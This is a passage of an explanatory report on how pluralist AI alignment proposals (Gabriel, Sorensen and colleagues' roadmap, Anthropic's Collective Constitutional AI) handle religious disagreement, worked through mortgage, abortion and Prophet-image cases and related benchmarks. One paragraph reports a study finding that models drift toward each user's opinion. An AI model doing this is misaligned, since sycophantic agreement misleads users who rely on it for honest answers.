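# Secular pluralist alignment theory and religious disagreement about values

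## Gabriel's fair principles for people of different faiths

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on chosen values. Engineers have the technical task of making the system reliably do what they want. Someone also has to decide which values the system should act on, which is a normative question. The people who will live with the system disagree about values, often because they belong to different religions or to none.

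Several proposals aim to base that decision on terms that people of many convictions can accept, without assuming any religion or philosophy to be true. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, set out much of the theory in 2020. Two other AI companies tried public consultation in 2023, Anthropic with a project called Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and co-authors published a "Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment". This report calls the four "secular pluralist alignment" for convenience, though their authors do not use the term. "Secular" refers only to what the proposals assume, and they are meant for religious people too.

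Much of the vocabulary comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. He used "comprehensive doctrine" to mean a religious or philosophical view that covers much or all of how to live, such as Islam or utilitarianism. Reasonable pluralism is his claim that free people who reason well will continue to hold different comprehensive doctrines, because the evidence is hard to weigh and people interpret it through different life experiences. Rawls thought people could still accept the same principles for public life, each for their own religious or philosophical reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives the example of a Catholic who may accept a shared political conception of justice because the Second Vatican Council taught religious freedom, and a Kantian who may accept it because rational agents are autonomous.

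Three invented cases illustrate what the proposals would mean in practice. In the mortgage case, a Muslim asks a chatbot whether Islam permits an interest-bearing mortgage. This is a question within one faith, but Muslim authorities disagree on the answer. Most jurists count bank interest as the *riba* that the Qur'an forbids, while the European Council for Fatwa and Research ruled in 1999 that Muslims in Europe with no other way to buy a home could take such a loan. In the abortion case, a user who has mentioned no religion asks whether abortion is wrong, and the model needs an answer suited to people of different faiths. In the image case, a Muslim community asks that a shared model not draw the Prophet Muhammad for anyone. That rule would bind people outside the community, including other Muslims, some of whom may not object to such images. Persian and Ottoman painters depicted Muhammad,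 and some Shia Muslims still tolerate pictures of him.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel begins *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by arguing that AI should follow values rather than instructions, preferences or interests. A machine that follows instructions takes them too literally, one that follows people's preferences will serve foolish and malicious ones, and one that serves a person's interests still has no rule for resolving conflicts between people. He adds that engineers can only give a machine somebody's beliefs about value, not value itself, and that they need not wait for philosophers to decide whether objective values exist. This may already make a believer uneasy, because it treats revelation as one more thing that people believe.

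Gabriel argues that no existing moral theory is likely to capture the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either has implications that seem badly wrong in some situations or leaves too much open. Even someone who did have the true theory could not, given reasonable pluralism, persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Anyone who designed AI on that one doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and where the technology is powerful, this could become a form of domination. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for a fair way of choosing principles instead of trying to find the true ones. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he raises the possibility that somebody alive today already has the true moral theory and the rest of humanity refuses it, and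 asks how that person should treat everyone else.

An AI system can build on a doctrine without imposing it. A chatbot that answers the mortgage question in Islamic terms imposes nothing on a Muslim who wanted an Islamic answer, but a ban on drawing Muhammad, built into a model that everyone uses, binds people who never accepted the doctrine behind it. Gabriel's argument is strongest where one system must follow one rule for everyone, and much weaker where a system can answer different people differently.

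He says little about religion itself, and his remarks are in tension. He calls religious beliefs "the first port of call for much of humanity" in the search for values, but leaves them out of his list of candidates, which includes a welfare principle that favours the worst-off, an ethic of virtue, and an ethic of human relationships akin to the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Discussing the data from which a machine might learn values, he asks whether designers should exclude people who are "manifestly unethical (sociopathic) or unreasonable (fundamentalists)". He does not recommend this, or say who counts as a fundamentalist. Elsewhere he is more welcoming, saying that people may endorse shared principles for religious reasons, without setting their faith aside, and that human rights have Islamic justifications alongside African, Western and Confucian ones. A religious reader could fairly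 ask why Ubuntu made the list and Christianity did not, although a short list of examples shows little about what a fair procedure would produce.

### The believer who already has the truth

Gabriel sums up by calling the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical", a phrase he takes from Rawls. Some believers hold that God has revealed how people should live and that AI ought to follow this revelation. Gabriel does not call the revelation false, but he says that its truth would not entitle anyone to build it into a technology that governs others. For believers whose religion teaches that public institutions must obey revelation, this decides the question against them before any procedure has begun. A Catholic who accepts the Second Vatican Council's teaching on religious freedom gives up much less, because Catholic doctrine already limits what the truth entitles anyone to enforce.

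*Upholding human dignity in AI* (Machidon, 2024) draws on Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, to press the objection that consensus cannot define moral truth, and that an AI that follows consensus may drop human dignity once the majority loses interest in it. This is partly mistaken, because Machidon reads Gabriel as deferring to majority opinion, whereas Gabriel insists that people's existing beliefs may be mistaken and warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. A worry about stability remains, since protection for dignity that rests on agreement could end when the agreement lapses. Rawls's answer was that each party supports the shared principles from its own deeper convictions, so a Catholic's support for dignity need not change with public opinion. Machidon's remedy is similar. He appeals to United Nations rights documents and to the Rome Call for AI Ethics,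 which representatives of eleven religions joined in Hiroshima in 2024, and a text that many faiths sign looks much like an overlapping consensus.

Somebody must also judge whose disagreement counts as reasonable. By a reasonable person Rawls meant, roughly, someone who will propose and keep fair terms of cooperation and who accepts that others can reason well and still disagree. This is more a moral test than a test of evidence. The Future of Life Institute interviewer raised the hard case of religious fundamentalists who regard building advanced AI as playing God. Gabriel replied that a pluralist project might have to impose its values on people with fundamentalist views, and that "in a sense, they are dominated". He conceded that pluralism seems to rest on a moral claim that people have a right not to be dominated so long as they are prepared not to dominate others.

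The concession is candid, but it weakens the theory, since the theory's terms are then not neutral between all doctrines. It also fits the interviewer's example badly, because someone who wants nobody to build advanced AI may have no wish to rule over anyone, and so may pass Gabriel's test. The same difficulty arises whenever designers limit a model to "reasonable" answers, as in the Overton-window approach of Sorensen and co-authors.

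### Human rights and the right to leave a religion

Gabriel proposes three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles that people around the world already share, and he thinks human rights are the best candidate. Some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they believe in a contract between state and citizen, and others because these rights have a record of reducing harm.

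Gabriel still has doubts about relying on human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give a machine little guidance about what to pursue. Rights to food, health care or education would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot. As an alternative, Gabriel considers the AI ethics codes written by companies, governments and other bodies. A 2019 review of 84 such documents by Anna Jobin and colleagues found that they converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) but disagreed widely about what the principles meant. It also found too few contributions from Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus.

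Gabriel accepts that people may support a principle for different reasons, but he wants them to agree on what it means and to whom it applies, because otherwise a shared word conceals their disagreement. Freedom of religion is a difficult test of this requirement. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia objected to that clause and abstained in the final vote. Other Muslim-majority states, including Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey, voted in favour, and Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, cited the Qur'an in defence of the clause. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 instead refers to freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, which its drafters settled on after further objections to the word "change".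 In 1990 the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which forbids compelling anyone to convert to another religion or to atheism, contains no right to leave Islam, and subjects all its rights to the Shari'a (Islamic law).

The parties to this dispute can still agree on human rights, but only in terms too general to guide a machine. If a person asked a chatbot how to leave Islam, a model built on Article 18 would help, while one built on the Cairo text might warn them or refuse, and the makers of both could say that they respect human rights. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that principles do not determine their own application in particular cases. Here the parties also dispute the principle itself. Muslim governments stood on both sides in 1948, so this is not a dispute between Islam and everybody else.

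### Choosing without knowing one's faith

Another way to find fair principles is to consider what people would choose if nobody could favour themselves. Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be a Muslim, a Baptist or an atheist has good reason to reject a principle that favours Baptists. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would want to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want to keep some human control and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. He admits that they would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, and that it is too early to say which kinds will exist.

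Behind the veil, religious people must reason as though they had no particular faith, a burden they do not face when seeking an overlapping consensus, where they can reason from the faith they hold. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian, raised a closely related objection to public reason, the requirement that citizens settle basic political questions by reasons that all could accept. In *Religion in the Public Square*, his 1997 debate with Robert Audi, he pointed out that many religious people believe they *ought* to base their decisions about justice on their religion and do not regard this as optional. Asking them to refrain therefore means asking them to act against their religion, while secular citizens face no comparable demand.

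*Artificial Persons* explains that Rawls narrowed the requirement to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and that he let citizens bring religious arguments into politics if they later gave sufficient public reasons for the same conclusion. This does not help a believer whose only reason is religious. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas conceded more in his 2006 essay "Religion in the Public Sphere". He agreed that a liberal state cannot require all believers to separate their religious and political reasoning in this way, and he let them use purely religious language in public debate. Only parliaments, courts and administrators must keep to secular language. Someone must therefore translate religious arguments for these institutions, and Habermas asked secular citizens to share that work and to accept that religious speech may contain truth.

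Habermas's rule would let people argue from scripture in a consultation about a model's principles, while the company wrote the result in secular terms. This seems workable for a rule against deception, but it works less well for images of the Prophet. A drafter can translate "do not depict the Prophet" into respect for believers' feelings, but this omits the believers' own reason for the rule and allows other people's feelings to outweigh theirs.

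*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), by Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues, later tested the veil on a much narrower question in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were in fact bots. Some players had fields dense with trees and others had sparse ones. Participants chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible or help the most disadvantaged players. Some chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs. In the first study, their odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were about nine times as high as those of other participants, and in the next three they were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant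 effect.

Choices made behind the veil also tended to last. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged then moved to a position where the other principle would benefit them more. Among these participants, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The experiments lend some support to the idea that people choose more fairly when they do not know which choice would benefit them. But the veil hid only the quality of a field, not anyone's religion, and the participants in the main studies all lived in the United Kingdom. The experiments leave open whether a devout person can choose as if ignorant of their own faith, and whether they would stand by the choice afterwards.

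### Adding up opinions

The remaining approach combines people's views as they are, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual rankings into a collective one. Its results are discouraging. Suppose three groups of equal size must decide whether to draw Muhammad for nobody, only for scholars, or for anyone.

| Group | Ranks highest | Ranks next | Ranks lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
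| Devout objectors | nobody | scholars | anyone |
| Historians | scholars | anyone | nobody |
| Free-speech advocates who dislike vetting | anyone | nobody | scholars |

Two of the three groups prefer "nobody" to "scholars", two prefer "scholars" to "anyone", and two prefer "anyone" to "nobody", so the majority's preferences are circular. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoiding making one person a dictator.

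Gabriel adds that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and that no method of adding them up can settle whose views should count. He has more hope for democratic discussion and voting on an AI's highest-level rules, because a vote can make those rules legitimate as well as decide what they are. But people would first have to agree on the forum, the voting method and whether individuals or states should vote, and the paradoxes may recur when they make those choices. In *some notes on value alignment*, Bashir admires Gabriel's work but finds that it largely sets aside who controls the procedure. Bashir argues that when people start from incompatible foundations, no one can run the procedure from a neutral position. A European social democrat and an Islamic scholar might both want AI to filter speech, but they would define the prohibited speech differently.

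Gabriel's later work focuses more on what designers owe to the people AI affects. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argues that AI systems in socially important roles must meet a standard of public justification. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which he wrote with Geoffrey Keeling, applies this idea to alignment, understood as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common targets, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", as incomplete and based on the wrong kind of justification. They argue that AI should instead be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. For a religious community, the question then becomes whether it has been given reasons it could accept, rather than whether its doctrine prevails. This approach still faces the problem of the fundamentalist, since a community may reject every reason that others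 can share. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours putting less effort into involving people in training and more into holding AI to account, through indirect democratic oversight and justifications that people can contest.

### Mortgage, abortion and image

The mortgage case is the easiest for Gabriel's routes. Human rights protect the questioner's freedom to practise Islam but don't cover interest. People behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be that Muslim, so they would probably want a model that can explain Islamic rulings on Islamic terms, including both the permissive ruling of 1999 and the stricter majority view. It would be absurd for all of humanity to vote on whether interest is *riba*, since most voters would not be Muslims, but people could sensibly vote for a general rule that a model answers within a faith when a user asks it to. Someone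 would still have to decide which scholars speak for the faith.

Abortion is harder. The Universal Declaration gives everyone a right to life without specifying whether "everyone" includes the unborn, while the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The veil of ignorance doesn't settle the question either, because Rawls's principles, as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, begin with equal basic liberties for each person, and the parties need to know who is a person before they can apply them. Rawls himself wrote in a footnote to *Political Liberalism* (1993) that any reasonable balance of political values would give a woman a qualified right to abortion in the first trimester. He later explained that this was his opinion and not an argument. A company's policy team could also confuse the two. A vote would probably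 have different results in Sweden and Nigeria. People are most likely to agree that the model should set out the main positions and decline to choose, though a user who believes that abortion is killing may see this as a moral failure.

In the image case, the model cannot give each side its own answer. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration protects expression, and Article 22 of the Cairo Declaration forbids using information to violate the dignity of prophets. Gabriel warns that a system that simply counts preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom, which weighs against the community's request. The community would answer that it is describing a duty towards something sacred, not a preference. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that current alignment work considers harm and fairness but not values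 such as sacredness. Parties behind the veil will tend to permit the drawing if they think only of harm and fairness, but they might not if they take seriously the chance of being a Muslim for whom it is a grave wrong.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* proposes that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This attractive idea is hard to apply when someone has to weigh a believer's claim that nobody depict the Prophet against a historian's claim to reconstruct a damaged Ottoman miniature. The result of a vote would depend heavily on whether the voters were the model's users, the citizens of the company's home country, or the world population, about a quarter of which is Muslim. Anthropic chose Americans for Collective Constitutional AI, its attempt at a fair procedure with real participants.

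## Three ways for a model to represent religious disagreement

Gabriel's theory concerns how to choose an AI system's principles and leaves open what a model should write when a user asks a question on which people disagree. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) offers three standards for this. Under Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone names. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The paper's examples of perspectives are cultures, schools of thought and particular values. It does not work through a religious case, but its definitions apply to religion fairly easily.

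### Giving every reasonable answer

Write *x* for a question, *y* for a possible answer and *M* for the model. A correct answer is one that someone can verify conclusively, or one that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Developers may add restrictions of their own, for example on grounds of safety. If *R* is the set of all pairs of a question and a reasonable answer to it, and *Y* is the set of all possible answers, the Overton window for a question is

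W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}

W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to *x*. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning it gives all the reasonable answers and no unreasonable ones. It can combine these answers in a single response.

In the mortgage case, the window includes at least the strict majority view and the permissive ruling of 1999. The model can also state some things as correct, such as that the European Council for Fatwa and Research issued that ruling. This standard suits the abortion case well, because the user has named no religion and the model can set out the main positions. It doesn't suit the image case, where the model must either draw the Prophet or not. Describing the dispute instead of drawing would give the objectors what they asked for.

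To find the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling people on which answers are reasonable, keeping those that reach a minimum level of support. This could exclude answers from a small faith. Jews make up about 0.2% of the world's population, so a worldwide poll with a 1% threshold would remove every answer that only Jews give, while the same poll in Israel could keep them. A small faith's answer might still qualify through evidence, but the definition doesn't specify whether scripture or religious experience counts, and a secular panel might accept neither. Developers' own restrictions could also remove a widely supported answer. If a patient asked whether to accept a blood transfusion, a cautious company might leave out the Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal, however many people shared it.

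Members of large faiths have a different complaint. A Catholic may believe that God forbids abortion and object to seeing this commandment listed as one option among several. A defender may reply that the model can report the teaching in full, including the claim that it binds everyone, and that listing views does not make them equally true. This is a good reply about what the list says, but a list still presents the matter as a choice, which the Catholic denies it is. Giving only the Catholic answer to a user who had mentioned no religion would be worse, because the model would then impose a doctrine in just the way Gabriel warned against.

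Sorensen and colleagues worry about false balance, in which a model presents a weak view as equal to a strong one because someone chose the range of reasonable answers badly. They suggest that the model state the support or certainty behind each answer, though they note that language models were poor at this. Support is often easy to report on religious questions. For example, a model can say that most jurists forbid the mortgage and one council allows it. Certainty is much harder to report because a believer and an atheist disagree about what would make a religious claim more or less certain.

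### Answering from within a faith

Let *A* be a set of perspectives that a model should be able to adopt. Given a question *x* and a perspective *a* from *A*, the model produces a response M(x, a). The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if, for each *a*, its response is consistent with that perspective or follows from it.

Steering suits the mortgage case best because the question already names Islam, but Islam is divided on the answer. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a specific ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer, while members of a group may still disagree, so an Overton window may be useful within the group. A model steered to the European Council's rulings would therefore permit the loan on the Council's conditions, while a model steered to "Islam" should report both rulings.

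Someone must still decide who belongs to the group. Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, who defended the freedom to change one's religion at the United Nations in 1948, was an Ahmadi. Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims, but Pakistan amended its constitution in 1974 to declare that they are not. A developer takes a side in that dispute whether they include Ahmadi rulings among Islamic answers or leave them out.

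Developers must also decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of what to disallow, and they admit that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. Many religious people hold that homosexual acts are sinful. One company might let a model explain and apply that teaching when a user asks, while another might classify the same answer as hateful, and the definition gives neither company a reason to change its policy.

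A broad label can also reduce a faith to a stereotype, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest considering several attributes together, so that a model might answer as a Lebanese Shia woman would and not merely as "a Muslim". There is some evidence that models do stereotype faiths. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites a case study in which models turned distinct Catholic claims into generalised perspectives, and another study in which models' advice about joining and leaving a religion varied systematically with the religion. Models can also get a tradition wrong. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes a test of Islamic law across seven schools of jurisprudence, in which the best model was correct 68% of the time and made things up 21% of the time.

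Even a well-informed model may change its answer to suit the person asking. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model can look pluralistic across all its users while agreeing with each one, so that nobody encounters a view they dislike. In a small test on contested questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's opinion and seldom gave principled grounds for doing so. This matters for steering because religious traditions often tell their members things they do not want to hear. A model that switches to the permissive ruling on mortgages because a Muslim user complains about the strict one is following the user rather than Islam.

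Steering helps less in the other two cases. The user who asks about abortion hasn't specified a perspective, so the model still needs a default. A steerable model could refuse to draw Muhammad for devout objectors and draw him for art historians, but the community asked that it not draw him for anyone.

### Answering in proportion

Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, *G*. A model meets the standard if, for any question, it is as likely to give each answer as the members of *G* are:

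P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model answers *y* when someone asks *x*, and the right side is the share of *G* who would answer *y*.

Suppose 60% of people in some country think abortion is the woman's own decision, 35% think it is always wrong, and 5% think it is permissible until the soul enters the fetus, which many Muslim jurists place at 120 days. If users ask the model about abortion 100 times, it will give the first answer about 60 times, the second about 35 times and the third about 5 times. Each user sees only one answer, and if ten users ask, there is a 60% chance that none sees the third.

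This may still be better for a small group than an Overton window with too high a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, an Overton-pluralistic model would always give the first two answers and never the third, while with a threshold of 1% it would always give all three. How well a minority is represented therefore depends at least as much on the threshold as on the choice between the two standards.

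The results are odd in the other two cases. A Muslim who disliked the model's first answer about a mortgage could ask again until it permitted the loan. If 5% of *G* believed that nobody should draw the Prophet, the model would refuse about 5% of requests to draw him, which would satisfy no one who believes every such image is wrong.

Sorensen and colleagues propose the standard mainly for uses such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. They point out that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they warn that a common but harmful opinion would appear often in the model's answers. They add that nobody has settled which population a general chatbot should match, and that there may be no data on how people would answer many open-ended questions.

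Matching the whole population can also hide serious errors about the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall rate of 50% right, although it is badly wrong about both groups. If the groups were Catholics and atheists, checking the overall rate would not reveal that the model had swapped their answers.

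### Altman's weighted average

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described an aim that sounds like distributional pluralism. In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view". He was speaking loosely, and a moment earlier he had said of the users' collective view, "I don't want to say average". He also said that the people whose views should count were OpenAI's users for now and humanity eventually.

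An average is very different from a distribution. In the abortion example, if the view that abortion is the woman's decision scores 1, the view that it is always wrong scores 0, and the 120-day view scores 0.5, the weighted average is 0.625, a position that nobody in the country holds. A distributionally pluralistic model would keep the three views separate and never give that answer. Altman also did not specify the weights, while the formal definition sets each view's weight to its share of *G*.

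Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI may lose what defines each religious tradition, pulling them all towards the middle or favouring Western religions (Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*). He said that living traditions learn from outsiders organically, whereas AI often mixes everything together and "makes sense of none of it". He was speaking of AI in general, not of Altman. His objection is strong against averaging doctrines, since the 120-day rule makes sense only within a particular account of the soul. It is weaker against the three formal standards, which all keep the answers distinct, though a model could still garble a tradition within a single answer.

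Altman's other comments are closer to steerable pluralism. When Carlson asked whether he would accept an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are, Altman replied that users should be allowed to hold that view and that the AI should not tell them they are wrong or immoral. To both reflect an average and leave each user's considered beliefs alone, a chatbot would have to use the average only as a default.

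Sorensen and colleagues include something like Altman's average as one way to score a model's responses. Each member of a chosen jury rates a response, and a formula called a welfare function combines the ratings. In one family of these functions, a parameter α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. At α = 0, the score is the plain average. At α = 1, it is the geometric mean, which multiplies all *n* ratings together and takes the *n*th root. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating.

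This setting matters a lot in the image case. For example, 95 of 100 jurors might rate drawing the Prophet at 0.9 and declining at 0.6, while the other 5, who are devout, rate drawing at 0.01 and declining at 1.

| Response | Plain average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest rating (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Decline | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The model should draw under the first two formulas and decline under the third. All three assume that people's ratings are comparable. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers deny that values can be traded off in this way. A devout juror may well agree and refuse to put a number on sacrilege.

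### Training for pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training was making models less distributionally pluralistic. A model first learns to predict text, which encourages it to give each answer about as often as it occurs in its training data. Developers then train it on human ratings or examples of good answers, which does nothing to preserve those proportions.

They tested this by comparing models before and after alignment training, using questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international opinion surveys, and a 120-question personality test. They measured the gap between the models' answers and people's answers by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

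| Model | US opinion, before | US opinion, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

After alignment, almost every model moved further from the human answers. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26, and the aligned Gemma was twice that far from Americans. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the researchers could not confirm that the two versions they compared were the same model before and after alignment. These models are now old, and the figures combine questions on many subjects, so they are weak evidence about religion in particular.

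Later researchers have shown that developers can train for pluralism directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the share of respondents who chose each answer in American opinion surveys, which included questions about religion. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced its average distance from the human answers, on a different measure, from 0.22 to 0.13. But a model that Jo trained similarly on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

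Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give many perspectives in one answer. They rewarded a model for covering the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating itself. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average coverage score to 46.7, from 27.2 when they only prompted it for several perspectives. However, another model wrote the reference list, which people then reviewed, and a model would earn no reward for covering a faith missing from it. The reward for not repeating itself might also discourage a model from giving Catholic and Orthodox reasons separately where they sound alike.

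*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's behavior also depends on whose feedback developers use. The study collected ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans, and models behaved differently depending on whether the ratings used in training came from liberals or conservatives, men or women, and Black or white participants. Keeping all the raters' disagreements in the training data reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. The study recorded gender, age, ethnicity and politics but not religion, so its data can't show whether devout raters would have produced a different model.

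Disagreements within a faith have received even less attention. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views it should represent. None tested Overton pluralism within a subgroup. Showing that a model covers the range of opinion among Muslims in the mortgage case would require such a test.

### How often models mention religion

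A more basic test is whether models bring up religion at all. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes the Religious Representation Benchmark, which comes from a consortium of Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. Its 150 questions, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" and "What happens after we die?", do not mention religion, but religious people might have something to say about them. Most come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and consortium members wrote others. The instructions for filtering the conversations gave "Is abortion morally acceptable?" as an example of a question to keep.

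The researchers asked 27 models each question once, with no system prompt. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged all the answers, including its own. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full marks, whatever its quality. The average score was 0.084, so religion appeared in about one answer in twelve. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 stood out for mentioning religion more often.

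Wingate and colleagues compared this with what people expect. They asked 1,125 American adults to read ten questions each and rate whether an answer would refer to religion, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes"). The average rating was around 3 ("Maybe"). Religious people gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also gave moderate ones. People's expectations correlated weakly with the models' behaviour (0.257).

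The gap is probably real, but the benchmark exaggerates its size. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models, so the average of 0.084 does not describe ordinary questions. The survey introduced its items as "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might arise between two ordinary people, which may have prompted respondents to think about religion. People may also expect different things from a friend and a chatbot. The judge could also be strict. When a user asked what to do after a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, and still scored zero. The researchers conclude that models neglect religion more on practical matters such as grief than on abstract ones, but they also report relatively high scores on grief.

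One of their examples shows how the benchmark can conflict with Overton pluralism. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 gave an age of about 13.8 billion years and did not mention religion. Wingate and colleagues count this as an omission and suggest that the answer could have included creation narratives and young-earth views. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, however, the question has a scientifically verified answer, and adding a young-earth view as an alternative would be false balance. The benchmark and Overton pluralism do not conflict on questions about forgiveness or marriage, where a model that never mentions religion leaves out answers that large parts of the population would give.

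Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model might mention religion as one possible resource, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, but they do not want religion in every answer. An interviewer for Sinai and Synapses, a project on religion and science, objected that the consortium presents religion as a special interest seeking better treatment, when religion could be a voice for humanity as a whole.

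Silence about religion does not show that a model holds secular views. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4-turbo and a range of mostly small open models two questionnaires about religion, one of them based on the Pew Research Center's classification of Americans. Most models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one fell into the "Solidly Secular" group. The researchers had expected secular answers because they thought the models' training text was largely secular. Some of the questions, such as how often the respondent attends religious services, make little sense for a machine, and the models are older than those in the benchmark. In any case, the two findings are compatible, because a model may choose the religious option when a questionnaire offers one and still advise a heartbroken user to call a friend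 without mentioning prayer.

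## A public vote on a chatbot's principles

Gabriel called for a fair procedure for choosing an AI's principles, and Collective Constitutional AI was an attempt to run one. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a model on the rules with the broadest support. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) cite Gabriel and present the method as one possible way to achieve fairness, because every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote.

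### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by religion. The sample included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not skew the sample much, but it would have excluded nearly all members of communities that avoid such technology, such as the Amish.

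The participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, none of which mentioned religion. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP alone moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed those it considered hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, concedes that some of these decisions were subjective. If someone had proposed that the AI teach that homosexual acts are sinful, a moderator could have removed the statement as hateful before anyone voted on it.

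Polis then sorted participants into two opinion groups. It placed people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm used the map to divide them into groups. Group A had 708 people and Group B had 386 before the researchers removed invalid participants.

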